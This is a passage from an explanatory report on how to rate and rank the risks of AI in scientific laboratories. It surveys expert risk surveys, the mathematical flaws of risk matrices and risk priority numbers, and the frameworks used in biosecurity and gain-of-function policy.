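The means are so close that we can learn very little from the order within the top five. The experts' estimates of the chance of catastrophe are more informative. They rated competition and dangerous capabilities equally severe on average, but thought dangerous capabilities about five percentage points more likely to end in catastrophe. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if governments and companies added no new safeguards.

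The severity scale partly explains why that sounds so pessimistic. MIT FutureTech defines a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, losses of at least $100 billion, or comparable damage in any of eight other areas, and experts had to use the highest level that applied. The scale therefore treats a million deaths and $100 billion as equally severe, which equates to $100,000 per death, compared with $20 million in OpenAI's newer framework. A wave of cybercrime that cost $100 billion would count as a catastrophe even if it killed nobody. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not match across kinds of harm, and that some experts may have focused on the kinds that are easiest to measure.

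The scale also has no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. During testing, the team raised the financial threshold for a catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion because some risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage a year, but left the top of the "severe" level at $10 billion.

The experts' estimates may also be too high. They are specialists in AI risk, some of whom volunteered, and Saeri and colleagues note that subject experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. The biosecurity forecasters' median for a major human-caused epidemic was much lower, at 0.3% a year, or about 1.5% over five years. The MIT category of weapons and cyberattacks is far broader, so the figures don't contradict each other. But a laboratory shouldn't take 21% as the chance that its own work will contribute to a catastrophe.

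The experts disagreed most about the largest harms. Most experts' average severity scores were near "substantial", the middle level, but they differed sharply on the chance of catastrophe. When the experts named their top three concerns, no risk got votes from more than 27% of them. Overreliance on AI came eighth in that vote but 20th for severity, so a risk's rank depends partly on how the question is asked.

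### Who is vulnerable and who is responsible

In the survey, the experts also rated how vulnerable each group is to the risks and how responsible it is for addressing them. They considered AI users and other affected people, such as consumers and employees, highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all the risks. They rated the vulnerability of companies that supply computing power and data at only 2 out of 5 for most risks. They gave the highest responsibility ratings to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, and gave affected people a 2 or 3.

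In risk management, the people vulnerable to a risk are often not the ones responsible for preventing it. Airline passengers are vulnerable to a faulty engine, but engineers and regulators have to prevent the fault. This becomes a problem when the responsible party can save money by doing less. Saeri and colleagues argue that the laws and liability rules that address this problem in other industries are weak or missing for AI.

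The responsibility ratings are less useful for choosing a mitigation because Saeri and colleagues define responsibility as a mixture of obligation, ability and causal influence. A rating of 5 could mean that a developer ought to act, is able to act, or caused the problem. A laboratory making its own list should rate these separately. For example, a DNA supplier may have done nothing to create a risk but still be best placed to stop an order.

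Saeri and colleagues counted the experts as agreeing if at least 90% of ratings were within one point of the median and more than 60% were exactly on it. By that test, the experts agreed on 81% of the cases with a median of 5 ("extremely vulnerable") but only 14% of those with a median of 3 ("moderately vulnerable"). Some of this difference comes from the test itself, because 5 is the highest rating and can only be the median if about half the experts or more chose it, which is already close to 60%, whereas the median can be 3 even when few experts chose 3.

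The survey had no sample of the general public, which the experts considered among the most exposed groups. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on whether the public would have answered differently. It compares a 2024 survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers with 2023 polling of the British public. Both groups chose disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime as their top three harms. But only 9% of the researchers thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the public.

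Researchers may therefore be fairly good at guessing which harms worry the public, but much worse at guessing whether the public would accept them. The comparison is rough, since the researchers came from 92 countries and under 8% of those invited completed the survey. Neither group was asked specifically about AI in laboratories, and the public may know too little about this use of AI to have settled views.

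### Do raters agree?

If two careful people rate the same risk differently, a priority list may reflect the choice of rater more than the danger. In *Further thoughts on the utility of risk matrices*, Ball and Watt (2013) found that different assessors gave vastly different ratings to the same hazard in public leisure activities, including travel. The ratings were still widely scattered after the assessors had spent a long time learning and reflecting. Ball and Watt attribute the differences to assessors' beliefs and worldviews, and conclude that matrices used this way may give an "artificial and even untrustworthy picture" of which hazards matter most.

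Those hazards were fairly familiar. Raters have much less experience with an AI agent running a chemistry laboratory, so there is little reason to expect them to agree more about its risks. Even harm that has already happened is hard to rate consistently. Vei and colleagues cite research showing that curators of the AI Incident Database, another public collection, often give the same incident different severity ratings, partly because their information is incomplete.

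Some disagreement arises because raters interpret the words on the scale differently. Sherman Kent, an American intelligence analyst, recalled that he and his colleagues had agreed in 1951 to call an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When he later asked them what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. "Unlikely" is just as open to interpretation unless the scale gives it a number. The Australian pilot defined it as 5% to 30%, but the estimates of two raters who choose it could still differ by up to a factor of six.

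Murphy and Matthews (2026), in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, point out that the teams that build AI systems have reasons to rate risks low, because a high rating may delay a project or require spending on safeguards. Early estimates also tend to anchor later ones. If a senior chemist first calls a risk "rare", colleagues may hesitate to say "possible".

Murphy and Matthews propose replacing broad judgements with 64 factors that a team can check. An assessor would ask whether anyone has tested for bias, whether the application is new, and how often similar problems have occurred, rather than how likely a biased result is. For the toxicity predictor, the assessor might ask whether its training data include compounds like the new ones, and who has the password. Two people are more likely to agree on such answers than on a likelihood category. Someone still has to decide how much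 each answer counts, so part of the judgement moves from the assessor to whoever designs the form.

Using several raters also helps, because averaging cancels out some of their random errors, though it doesn't remove a bias they all share, such as wanting the project to go ahead. An average can also hide disagreement. Ratings of 3, 3 and 3 have the same mean as 1, 3 and 5, but the second set suggests that someone knows something the others don't, or is imagining a different event. The team should collect ratings separately before any discussion, ask the people who gave the highest and lowest ratings to explain them, and record the full range. More testing may settle a disagreement about facts, but not one about how much a harm matters.

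### The costs of asking more people

The clearest benefit of wider participation is the information that participants bring. Trial workers know whether people actually wear their gloves in hot weather, and patients know which details in their records would embarrass them. Even though Stanford's panel consisted entirely of academics, it found new risks in most of the small projects it read. Bernstein and colleagues call the absence of community stakeholders an obvious limitation.

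Consulting widely also takes time. Stanford's first year required at least 82 readings, two for each of 41 proposals, before any meetings or replies. Stanford HAI warns the National Science Foundation that new review requirements need more time and expertise, and suggests adding one or two people to existing panels instead of setting up new ones. Most of the researchers interviewed in the first year were happy to write a page, but nearly all said they wouldn't have time for a heavier process. A laboratory could limit the work by consulting widely only about uses that could cause serious or irreversible harm.

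Open consultations also favour groups that are already organised. A trade association can send a lawyer to every meeting, while trial workers on short contracts may not hear that a consultation is happening. If ratings are summed, an industry can gain influence by getting itself listed as several groups. Under the worst-off rule, one group can move a risk to the top by exaggerating. In the earlier example, companies could bring risk B level with risk A by raising their rating from 4 to 5. Asking every group for reasons and evidence would make it harder to distort the results, as would paying the people with the least money to attend.

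A proper explanation of a misuse risk may contain the information an attacker needs, so the team can split the rating between two groups. A small group with permission to see the details would estimate how likely the misuse is and how many people it could harm. A wider group, including members of the public, would see only those estimates and a description of the consequences, and would judge how bad the outcome would be and how much protection is worth paying for. For example, they could say whether a one in 1,000 yearly chance of 50 deaths in their town is acceptable without knowing which compound was involved.

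However, the wider group would have to trust the figures, and the people who produced them might work for the laboratory. An independent specialist with the same access could check the estimates and tell the group how far they agree with them.

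## Combining ratings into one score

The rule a team uses to combine its ratings can change which risk ranks first. Suppose a laboratory rates the severity and likelihood of three risks from 1 to 5. Someone could steal its toxicity predictor to look for poisons, a robot could leave a hazardous mixture on a bench, and a language model could put invented references into a report.

| Risk | Severity | Likelihood | Lookup table | Product | Sum | Worst rating |
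|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen predictor | 5 | 1 | Medium | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Hazardous mixture | 3 | 2 | Medium | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Invented references | 2 | 4 | Medium | 8 | 6 | 4 |

The Australian grid, used here as the lookup table, rates all three risks as medium. Multiplying the ratings ranks the references first and the theft last. Adding them makes those two risks tie, and taking the worst rating ranks the theft first.

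The designers of a lookup table can set every cell by judgement, without following a formula. Multiplying ratings imitates the calculation of expected loss, which multiplies a harm's likelihood by its size to give the average loss if the same situation arose many times. Taking the worst rating prevents good ratings from hiding a bad one. This works well for combining ratings of different kinds of harm, but not for combining severity with likelihood, because a trivial harm that is certain to happen would get the same score as the theft.

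Under the car safety standard ISO 26262, engineers rate how severe a hazard is, how often drivers are exposed to it and how well they could control it, then add the ratings. A total of 7 puts the hazard in the lowest of four safety levels, and 10 puts it in the highest. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) reports that moving a borderline case from the highest level to the next one down, a difference of one point, can halve the development work.

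### Arithmetic on ordinal scales

Adding or multiplying ratings is questionable when the scales are ordinal. Wheeler (2011) explains in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers* that addition only makes sense if the steps between ratings are equal, and multiplication also needs a true zero. For example, 20°C is ten degrees warmer than 10°C but not twice as hot, because the Celsius scale has equal steps but an arbitrary zero. Severity ratings often have neither equal steps nor a true zero.

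The team could therefore label its top category 10 instead of 5 without changing the order of the categories. The product for the stolen predictor would double to 10, and the theft would move from last place to first, although the risk had not changed. Krisper also points out a different problem with scales that start at 0. If a team gives a likelihood of 0 to anything that has never happened, every unprecedented catastrophe gets a score of 0.

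The objection is weaker when each category covers a stated range of numbers. If every step on both scales is a tenfold increase, the ratings are roughly logarithms, and adding them is equivalent to multiplying the quantities they represent:

log(likelihood × severity) = log(likelihood) + log(severity)

On such scales, the expected loss from the stolen predictor would be about ten times that from the hazardous mixture. Adding the ratings ranks the two correctly (6 and 5), but multiplying them reverses the order (5 and 6). Multiplying is only appropriate if the ratings are proportional to the quantities they represent.

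Multiplying ratings is a mistake when each point on the scales represents a tenfold increase. It matters most for rare catastrophes, which end up ranked too low. A risk rated 1 for likelihood and 5 for severity has the same expected harm as one rated 3 for both, since each pair adds up to 6, but its product is 5 instead of 9.

### The risk priority number

The product that engineers calculate in failure mode and effects analysis is called the risk priority number:

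Risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

A high detection rating means the failure is hard to catch. The three ten-point scales allow 1,000 combinations, but Wheeler counts only 120 different products. Each product comes from between 1 and 24 combinations.

Very different risks can get the same score. A robot that could crush someone's hand might score 9 × 2 × 2 = 36, because the accident is severe but unlikely and sensors would probably prevent it. Invented references might also score 36, from 3 × 4 × 3. Wheeler gives an example from the car industry's manual, in which two faults that each affect about one vehicle in three both score 360. One is a safety hazard that occurs without warning, though engineers have a fairly good chance of catching it at the design stage. The other is a flaw in fit and finish that they can't catch.

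The scores are also unevenly spaced. The highest is 1,000 and the next is 900. Lowering one rating from 10 to 9 takes 100 points off the score if the other two ratings are 10, but only one point if they are both 1. A score of 360 is higher than the scores of 862 of the 1,000 possible combinations of ratings, even though it is only 36% of the maximum.

Krisper also objects to the detection rating, because being able to detect a hazard does not make it less severe. That is true, but early detection can prevent harm. An alarm that goes off before a reaction overheats lowers the risk, whereas a blood test that identifies a poison after the victim has fallen ill may do little. A team should count detection only if it comes early enough to help, and should not count the same alarm again when rating likelihood.

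Wheeler instead suggests rating each factor from 1 to 5 and writing the ratings as a three-digit code, with severity first, then occurrence, then detection. This gives 125 distinct codes, which can be ranked from highest to lowest without arithmetic. But occurrence and detection affect the ranking only when severity is tied. A failure coded 511 (very severe, but very unlikely and easy to catch) would outrank one coded 455 (slightly less severe, but almost certain and nearly impossible to catch). The code suits a team that has already decided to put severity first.

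### Cox's rules for colouring a matrix

A lookup table avoids explicit arithmetic, but people still expect its ratings to put larger risks above smaller ones. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, worked out what a matrix would have to look like to do that. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains the argument, which assumes that likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1 and that risk is their product. Cox proposes three rules:

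- **Weak consistency:** every risk in the highest category is larger than every risk in the lowest.
- **Betweenness:** a small increase in likelihood and severity can't move a risk straight from the lowest category to the highest.
- **Consistent colouring:** risks of the same size get the same rating, as far as a grid allows. Cox applies this strictly only to the highest and lowest categories.

Under weak consistency, a high cell cannot share an edge with a low one. Suppose a matrix has two rows and two columns, divided at 0.5, with the top right cell rated high and the top left cell rated low. A risk with severity 0.49 and likelihood 0.99 would be rated low, with an expected loss of about 0.49. A risk with severity 0.51 and likelihood 0.51 would be rated high, with an expected loss of about 0.26. This happens because cell borders are straight, while lines of equal risk are curves that cut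 across the cells.

Together, the three rules require every cell in the left column and bottom row to be low, and rule out high cells in the second column and second row. For a matrix with four equal rows, four equal columns and three risk levels, only one pattern is possible:

| Likelihood | Severity 0–0.25 | Severity 0.25–0.5 | Severity 0.5–0.75 | Severity 0.75–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75–1 | Low | Medium | High | High |
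| 0.5–0.75 | Low | Medium | High | High |
| 0.25–0.5 | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| 0–0.25 | Low | Low | Low | Low |

The Australian grid breaks this pattern, since it has medium cells in its left column and bottom row. But the pattern would be a poor guide for a laboratory, because it rates even the worst harm as low whenever the chance is below 25%. The bottom row has to be low because it includes likelihoods down to zero, where even a catastrophe has almost no expected loss. A laboratory that wants to separate a 20% chance of disaster from a one in a million chance needs more rows at the bottom of the scale, because changing the colour of the existing row would still give both the same rating.

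Even a matrix that follows the rules ranks few risks reliably. The medium category overlaps with the other two, and the matrix can't order two risks within the same category. Cox estimates that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

### How a matrix can rank risks backwards

Cox also showed that a matrix can do worse than chance. Take a matrix with two rows and two columns, divided at 0.5. It rates a risk as high if both likelihood and severity are above 0.5, low if both are below, and medium otherwise. Now suppose that more severe risks are always less likely, so that every risk lies on this line:

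Likelihood = 0.75 − severity

| Severity | Likelihood | Rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.65 | Medium | 0.065 |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | Low | 0.135 |
| 0.375 | 0.375 | Low | 0.141 |
| 0.45 | 0.30 | Low | 0.135 |
| 0.65 | 0.10 | Medium | 0.065 |

The matrix rates risks with a severity between 0.25 and 0.5 as low, although their expected losses are all at least 0.125. It rates all the others as medium, although their expected losses are 0.125 or less. If a team used the matrix to decide whether a medium risk was larger than a low one, it would be wrong every time, apart from ties at the boundary, while a coin toss would be right half the time.

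The reversal depends on where the team divides the matrix. If the team moved both dividing lines from 0.5 to 0.3, the risks in the middle would become high and the rest would stay medium, which is the correct order. A team can only choose good dividing lines if it already knows roughly where its risks lie.

The example also depends on treating expected loss as the right measure. A team that gives extra weight to catastrophes might accept a severity of 0.65 ranking above one of 0.375. But it would have no reason to accept the first row of the table, where a common, minor harm outranks a more severe one with twice the expected loss.

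AI in science is likely to produce this pattern of frequent minor harms and rare catastrophes. A language model may get a reference wrong every day, while a toxicity predictor may never help anyone carry out a poisoning. Laboratories fix or stop using tools that often injure people, so few harms are both common and severe. Teams also seldom write down risks that are both rare and trivial, so most of the risks they list are either common or severe.

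*Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) tested Cox's concern on 12 infections that can spread through blood transfusions. It used Canadian estimates of how common each infection was and severity scores assigned by judgement. The more severe infections were much rarer, with a correlation of −0.81, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ranking. Yet every infection the matrix rated medium had a larger calculated risk than every infection it rated low.

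The reversal appeared only when Vatanpour and colleagues added four invented cases that fitted the trend in the data. Two of these, with calculated risks of 0.21 and 0.5, were rated medium, while a real virus with an estimated risk of 10 was rated low. The matrix also lost a lot of detail. Among the real hazards rated low, the largest risk was about 1,000 times the smallest. The study covers only one set of hazards, but it suggests that lost detail is more common in practice than complete reversal.

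### Thirty matrices from the oil industry

Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel (2014), in *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices*, studied how engineers use matrices in the oil and gas industry. From 527 papers that mentioned risk matrices, they kept those published since 2000 that both recommended matrices and demonstrated one. Removing repeated examples left 30 papers. All 30 broke at least one of Cox's rules, and in eight, a risk in a medium cell could have a larger expected loss than risks in high cells.

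Their main example covers three things that could go wrong while drilling a well. Engineers rate likelihood and cost from 1 to 6 and multiply the two. Most of the papers gave higher numbers to worse outcomes, but five did the opposite, so that the lowest score marked the greatest risk. This table shows what happens to the example when the numbering is reversed:

| Outcome | Chance | Cost | Score if 6 is worst | Score if 1 is worst |
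|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe loss of drilling fluid | 40% | $1–5 million | 5 × 4 = 20 (first) | 2 × 3 = 6 (second) |
| Well-control problem | 10% | $5–20 million | 3 × 5 = 15 (second) | 4 × 2 = 8 (third) |
| Blowout | 5% | Over $20 million | 2 × 6 = 12 (third) | 5 × 1 = 5 (first) |

Reversing the numbering moves the blowout from last place to first, although the numbering is only a convention. Adding the ratings would avoid this particular fault. The sums are 9, 8 and 8 with the usual numbering, and 5, 6 and 6 with the reverse, where the lowest sum ranks first. Either way, the loss of drilling fluid comes first and the other two tie.

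The ranking also depends on where the boundaries between categories fall. The 5% chance of a blowout is at the top of its band, so an estimate of 5.1% would have raised the likelihood rating from 2 to 3 and the blowout's score from 12 to 18, ahead of the well-control problem. Thomas and colleagues tested this more generally by changing the width of the categories. According to JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014), a summary of their paper, the ranking changed with the width except when the scores for cost rose with the size of the loss.

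The top cost category covers the widest range of losses because it starts at $20 million and has no upper limit. It would also include a loss of $50 billion, about the scale of BP's Macondo disaster. A 5% chance of losing $20 million (an expected loss of $1 million) therefore goes in the same medium cell as a 5% chance of losing $50 billion (an expected loss of $2.5 billion).

Thomas and colleagues chose papers that promoted matrices in one industry, so their results don't show how common these faults are elsewhere. They examined the logic of the matrices and did not test whether companies that used them had more accidents. But they knew of no published study showing that matrices improve decisions about risk, although international standards recommend the method.

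### Designing a better matrix

A team can reduce several of these faults by designing the matrix differently. Levine (2012), in *Improving risk matrices*, recommends logarithmic scales, like the tenfold steps in the laboratory's severity scale, because they distinguish better between hazards of very different sizes. On the likelihood axis, bands of 0.1–1% and 1–10% would separate the experts' epidemic forecasts of 0.3% and 1.5% a year, which are both "rare" in the Australian pilot.

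Tenfold bands on both axes also make the colouring easier. Moving down one likelihood band and up one severity band leaves the expected loss about the same, so cells of similar risk lie along diagonals. Each cell covers a hundredfold range of expected loss, and neighbouring diagonals overlap. One diagonal of medium cells is enough to keep every high risk above every low one. A second medium diagonal prevents a risk near the corner of a low cell from becoming high after a small increase in both likelihood and severity. This works only if the lowest likelihood band stops above zero and the highest severity band has an upper limit. Otherwise, a risk rated low could again have a higher expected loss than one rated high.

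The labels on a risk matrix's categories also affect how well people compare risks. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised online experiments in which 2,699 members of the British public answered questions about hypothetical floods. In the first, a standard matrix was no better than a short paragraph of text for comparing risks. In the second, each category was five times larger than the last. Participants who saw the categories labelled 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 scored an average of 10.4 out of 18 on the comparison questions, compared with 7.6 for those who saw them labelled 1 to 5.

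These labels would also correct the multiplication if each step really is a fivefold increase. In the laboratory example, the stolen predictor and the invented references would both score 625 and the hazardous mixture 125, the same order as the sums. Sutherland and colleagues tested how well people understood the matrix, not whether they made better decisions at work, and few participants had used one before. Still, changing the labels takes almost no effort.

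Before relying on its matrix design, a team can test it by calculating the expected losses for a few risks with good data and checking whether the matrix ranks them in the same order. Vatanpour and colleagues recommend this kind of comparison where data are available. They also advise teams to consider whether their more severe risks are likely to be rarer.

### When a matrix is enough

Critics disagree about whether matrices are worth keeping. Krisper would avoid them altogether. *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* advises against them even in an emergency and suggests a very simple numerical estimate or an informal expert review instead. Vatanpour and colleagues would keep them, as long as the results inform a decision rather than determine it.

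The case for matrices is mostly practical. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, argues that they keep workshops on track, display a lot of information compactly and promote discussion, which is sometimes more useful than the rating. If a chemist and a safety officer put the same risk in different cells, they will probably find out why they disagree. Even Thomas and colleagues accept that a matrix may be better than nothing, because any method that gets people to talk about risks will help. But a team can have that discussion without a matrix. Wolters Kluwer, an information and software company, suggests that instead of debating whether a likelihood is 3 or 4, teams should work out how an accident could happen and whether the critical safeguards are reliable.

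A matrix is adequate for screening, and the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* describes it as a tool for that purpose. A laboratory with 60 risks could use one to separate those that need attention now from those that can wait until the next review. The laboratory only needs to tell large risks from small ones, and it can correct a mistake later. To guard against the faults that affect rare catastrophes, it should examine every risk in the top severity category more closely, whatever its likelihood rating.

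Numerical estimates are better when the team has to choose between risks with the same or neighbouring ratings, or divide a budget. They are also necessary for adding risks together. According to the international guidance quoted by Vatanpour and colleagues, no fixed number of low risks equals a medium one. For example, ten independent risks that each have a 3% chance of causing a serious accident might all be rated low, but together they have a 26% chance of causing at least one.

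Sometimes a team already has the numbers and loses information by converting them into categories. Krisper compares a car that leaks half a litre of oil a week with a plane that leaks 100 litres every six months. On two four-point scales, the car scores 2 × 3 = 6 and the plane 4 × 1 = 4, so the car looks worse. But over a year the plane leaks 200 litres and the car 26 (Krisper's figure of about 100 for the car is a slip).

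When the figures are uncertain, the team can use ranges. Suppose a misuse has a yearly chance of between 0.01% and 0.1% and would kill between 1,000 and 10,000 people, while faulty predictions kill about two people a year. The misuse would then cause an expected 0.1 to 10 deaths a year, so either risk could be larger. A matrix would hide that uncertainty by assigning each risk to a cell.

A probability distribution also shows which values within a range are more likely. Krisper recommends Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws thousands of random values from each distribution and combines them. Suppose that the likelihood and the death toll of the misuse are independent, and that within each range the true value is equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale. The misuse then has about a 24% chance of having the larger expected toll. The team would have reason to put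 the faulty predictions first, but also to look for better evidence about the misuse.

The simulation can also produce a loss exceedance curve, which shows the chance that losses will exceed any given amount. Two risks with similar averages can have very different chances of extreme losses. Faulty predictions that kill about two people a year will almost never kill 1,000 in one year, while the misuse might. A team could then set a limit on the chance of 1,000 deaths in a year, as well as comparing the averages.

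Krisper acknowledges that a numerical model can also leave out an important factor, and that someone still has to choose how much risk is tolerable. For deliberate misuse, the distributions would rest on the same weak evidence about intent as a likelihood rating. A team that can't justify a range should record that it doesn't know and say what evidence would change that.

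## How dual-use biology and cybersecurity have scored risk

Biosecurity specialists have rated the risk of deliberate misuse since long before laboratories used AI, with almost no attacks to check their ratings against. Computer security teams also rate the risk of deliberate harm, but they can learn within months which software flaws attackers used.

### Tucker's two ratings

Jonathan Tucker, an American arms control specialist, edited *Innovation, Dual Use, and Security* (2012), in which experts assessed 14 emerging biological and chemical technologies. The Arms Control Association's review of the book, *Managing the Security Risks of Emerging Technologies*, links the book's concern to rapid scientific advances and their global spread. Banning risky technologies is seldom attractive because, as *Double-Edged Innovations* (2010) points out, those that can do the most good can often do the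 most harm.

Under Tucker's framework, each expert rates the risk of misuse on four factors: how easily someone could get the technology, how much skill misuse would take, how much harm it could do, and how soon it could happen. The expert then rates governability, which is how well anyone could control the technology. Governability depends on whether the technology consists of equipment or information, how mature it is, how many fields it combines, how fast it is advancing, and how far it has spread across countries.

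Each technology gets two ratings, one for risk of misuse and one for governability, rather than a place in a ranked list. If the risk of misuse is low, governments only need to keep monitoring the technology. If it is medium or high, the governability rating helps them choose between laws, voluntary guidelines and informal measures such as training.

Keeping the two ratings apart is useful for AI because a single combined score would not show whether two equally risky tools need different controls. Suppose a laboratory robot and a toxicity predictor carry the same risk of misuse. If only three companies make the robot, a government could require them to check their customers. A similar rule would achieve little for a predictor that anyone can download, and the government would do better to control a later step, such as the sale of chemicals.

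A weakness of the risk rating is that three of its four factors bear mainly on likelihood and only one on the size of the harm. Suppose a team scores each factor from 1 to 3 and averages them. A technology that is easy to get, easy to misuse and available now, but could do little damage, would average 2.5. One that could kill thousands but is hard to get, hard to misuse and years away would average 1.5. None of the factors covers how many people want to cause harm. Because a different specialist assessed each technology, "medium" may also not mean the same thing in every chapter.

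*Biosecurity risk assessment in the life sciences* (2023), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), applies this kind of assessment to individual projects. Its toolkit includes a numerical scale for misuse potential and a matrix of probability and impact. A scientist could fill these in without a panel of experts, but would face the usual problems with risk matrices.

### The National Academies' four factors

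The US Department of Defense wanted to know which advances in synthetic biology, the engineering of organisms and their parts, deserved the most concern. It asked the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, for a framework. The National Academies' *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology* (2018) rates four factors:

| Factor | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Usability of the technology | Ease of use, cost, speed of development and remaining barriers |
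| Usability as a weapon | Production and delivery, number of casualties and predictability of the results |
| Requirements of actors | Expertise, resources and the size of organisation needed |
| Potential for mitigation | Preventing an attack, recognising it, tracing the attacker and treating the victims |

A single committee judged about a dozen capabilities, so its ratings are easier to compare than those in Tucker's book. Michael Imperiale chaired the committee, according to Denton's *NASEM Report* (2018). BioCentury's *National Academies recommends defense strategies against biosynthetic weapons* (2018) lists the three capabilities it ranked highest: recreating known viruses, making existing bacteria more dangerous, and producing harmful biochemicals. Creating an entirely new pathogen ranked near the bottom because nobody knew enough to design one reliably.

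The committee called its results "levels of concern" rather than levels of risk because it had not assessed whether anyone intended to use these capabilities. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) applies the same framework to AI tools and repeats that a formal risk assessment would need to consider intent.

Unlike Tucker, the committee included the available defences in its overall level of concern. A very dangerous capability with good defences could therefore receive the same overall level as a milder one with none. The first would call for maintaining vaccine stocks and the second for developing a new defence, so a team using this framework should keep the four ratings alongside the overall level.

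The framework's most useful feature for AI is that its users also identify bottlenecks, the barriers whose removal would change a rating. If a capability is rated low mainly because the bench work is difficult, a cheap robot that can do the work is a reason to rate it again. If a team records the bottleneck with the rating, it will know which developments to watch for. Otherwise, it may not reconsider the rating until the next annual review.

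### Gryphon's attempt to put numbers on risk

The most ambitious effort to quantify risk in this field concerned gain-of-function research, in which scientists give an organism new or stronger traits, often to learn how it might evolve. In October 2014 the American government paused funding for some of these experiments on influenza and two coronaviruses. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, then hired the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to assess the risks and benefits. CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate* puts the contract at $1.1 million.

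*Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016) describes an eight-month study by Gryphon. Gryphon estimated the risk of accidents numerically, assessed the risk of deliberate misuse using numbers for some parts and judgement for others, and described the benefits in words.

Even for accidents, Gryphon estimated relative risk, comparing a modified strain with an unmodified one, because too little was known about how often laboratory workers make mistakes and how often those mistakes infect someone. Whether a tenfold increase in risk is acceptable can depend on the original risk. If the natural strain has a one in a million chance each year of escaping and causing an epidemic, a modified strain that is ten times as risky has a one in 100,000 chance, which some people might accept. If the natural strain's chance is one in 1,000, the modified strain's is one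 in 100, which few people would accept.

A relative figure also depends on the comparator. A strain may look dangerous compared with seasonal flu but much less so compared with a historical pandemic strain. Casagrande's presentation included time to discuss the choice of comparator.

Gryphon's results varied widely between types of experiment. The government's biosecurity advisory board, the NSABB (2016), had set the terms of the study and used it to write its recommendations. The board concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function studies carried enough risk to need extra oversight. This finding is helpful for setting priorities and didn't require an absolute probability.

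Deciding whether the riskiest experiments are worth doing is harder. When benefits are described in words and risks are expressed as ratios, someone still has to weigh the two by judgement. The study was also difficult to check. Klotz (2015), in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific’s Report*, complained of having less than a month to comment on a thousand pages, and confined his analysis to the chapter on accidents. Outsiders need more time and expertise to find a doubtful assumption in a large model than to dispute a rating of "medium".

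After encountering gaps in the evidence during the Gryphon study, Ritterson and Casagrande argued in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* (2017) for research into how laboratory accidents happen. Researchers could collect much of the missing evidence, such as how often people spill samples or tear gloves, without endangering anyone, but they have no comparable way to measure how often someone will decide to start an epidemic.

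### Rules based on lists

American research rules long relied on lists rather than scores. The 2012 policy on dual-use research of concern applied to a project only if it used one of 15 agents and could produce one of seven experimental outcomes, such as making the agent more harmful. A 2014 policy gave universities and other institutions a role in oversight, and 2017 guidance covered potential pandemic pathogens. A 2024 policy combined these rules and expanded the list of agents.

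Reviewers will usually agree on whether an agent is on a list, but they may disagree on whether its risk is medium or high. However, a list only divides projects into two groups, with no distinctions of risk within each. It also can't include agents that nobody has thought of, so an AI-designed toxin with no close natural relative might be missing from every list.

In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that suspended funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and called for a new policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes that the outcomes in the order resemble those in the earlier policies. The new policy, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, is dated 20 July 2026 and supersedes the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024.

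The U.S. Government describes this as a shift from a list-based approach to a risk-based one. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, likewise contrasts the old list of pathogens with the new focus on consequences. In fact only the list of agents has gone. The policy still has seven outcomes, but they now apply to any biological agent, and reviewers must also judge likelihood and consequences:

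| Type of research | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function | Seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving a listed outcome, and could seriously harm society | No federal funding |
| Potentially dangerous gain-of-function | Could potentially produce a listed outcome, and could seriously harm society | Funding possible after independent review |

This works like a very small risk matrix without numbers. A "substantial risk" could mean 5% to one reviewer and 40% to another, and the difference could decide whether a project gets reviewed or banned. Serious harm to society includes a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system, but the policy sets no threshold in deaths or dollars.

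The likelihood test doesn't change with severity, either. Research "has the potential" for an outcome if experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes outcomes that are "technically possible, but highly unlikely". If reviewers apply this test literally, a one in 10,000 chance of a mild outbreak and a one in 10,000 chance of a pandemic both fall outside the definition, even though the expected loss from the pandemic is much larger.

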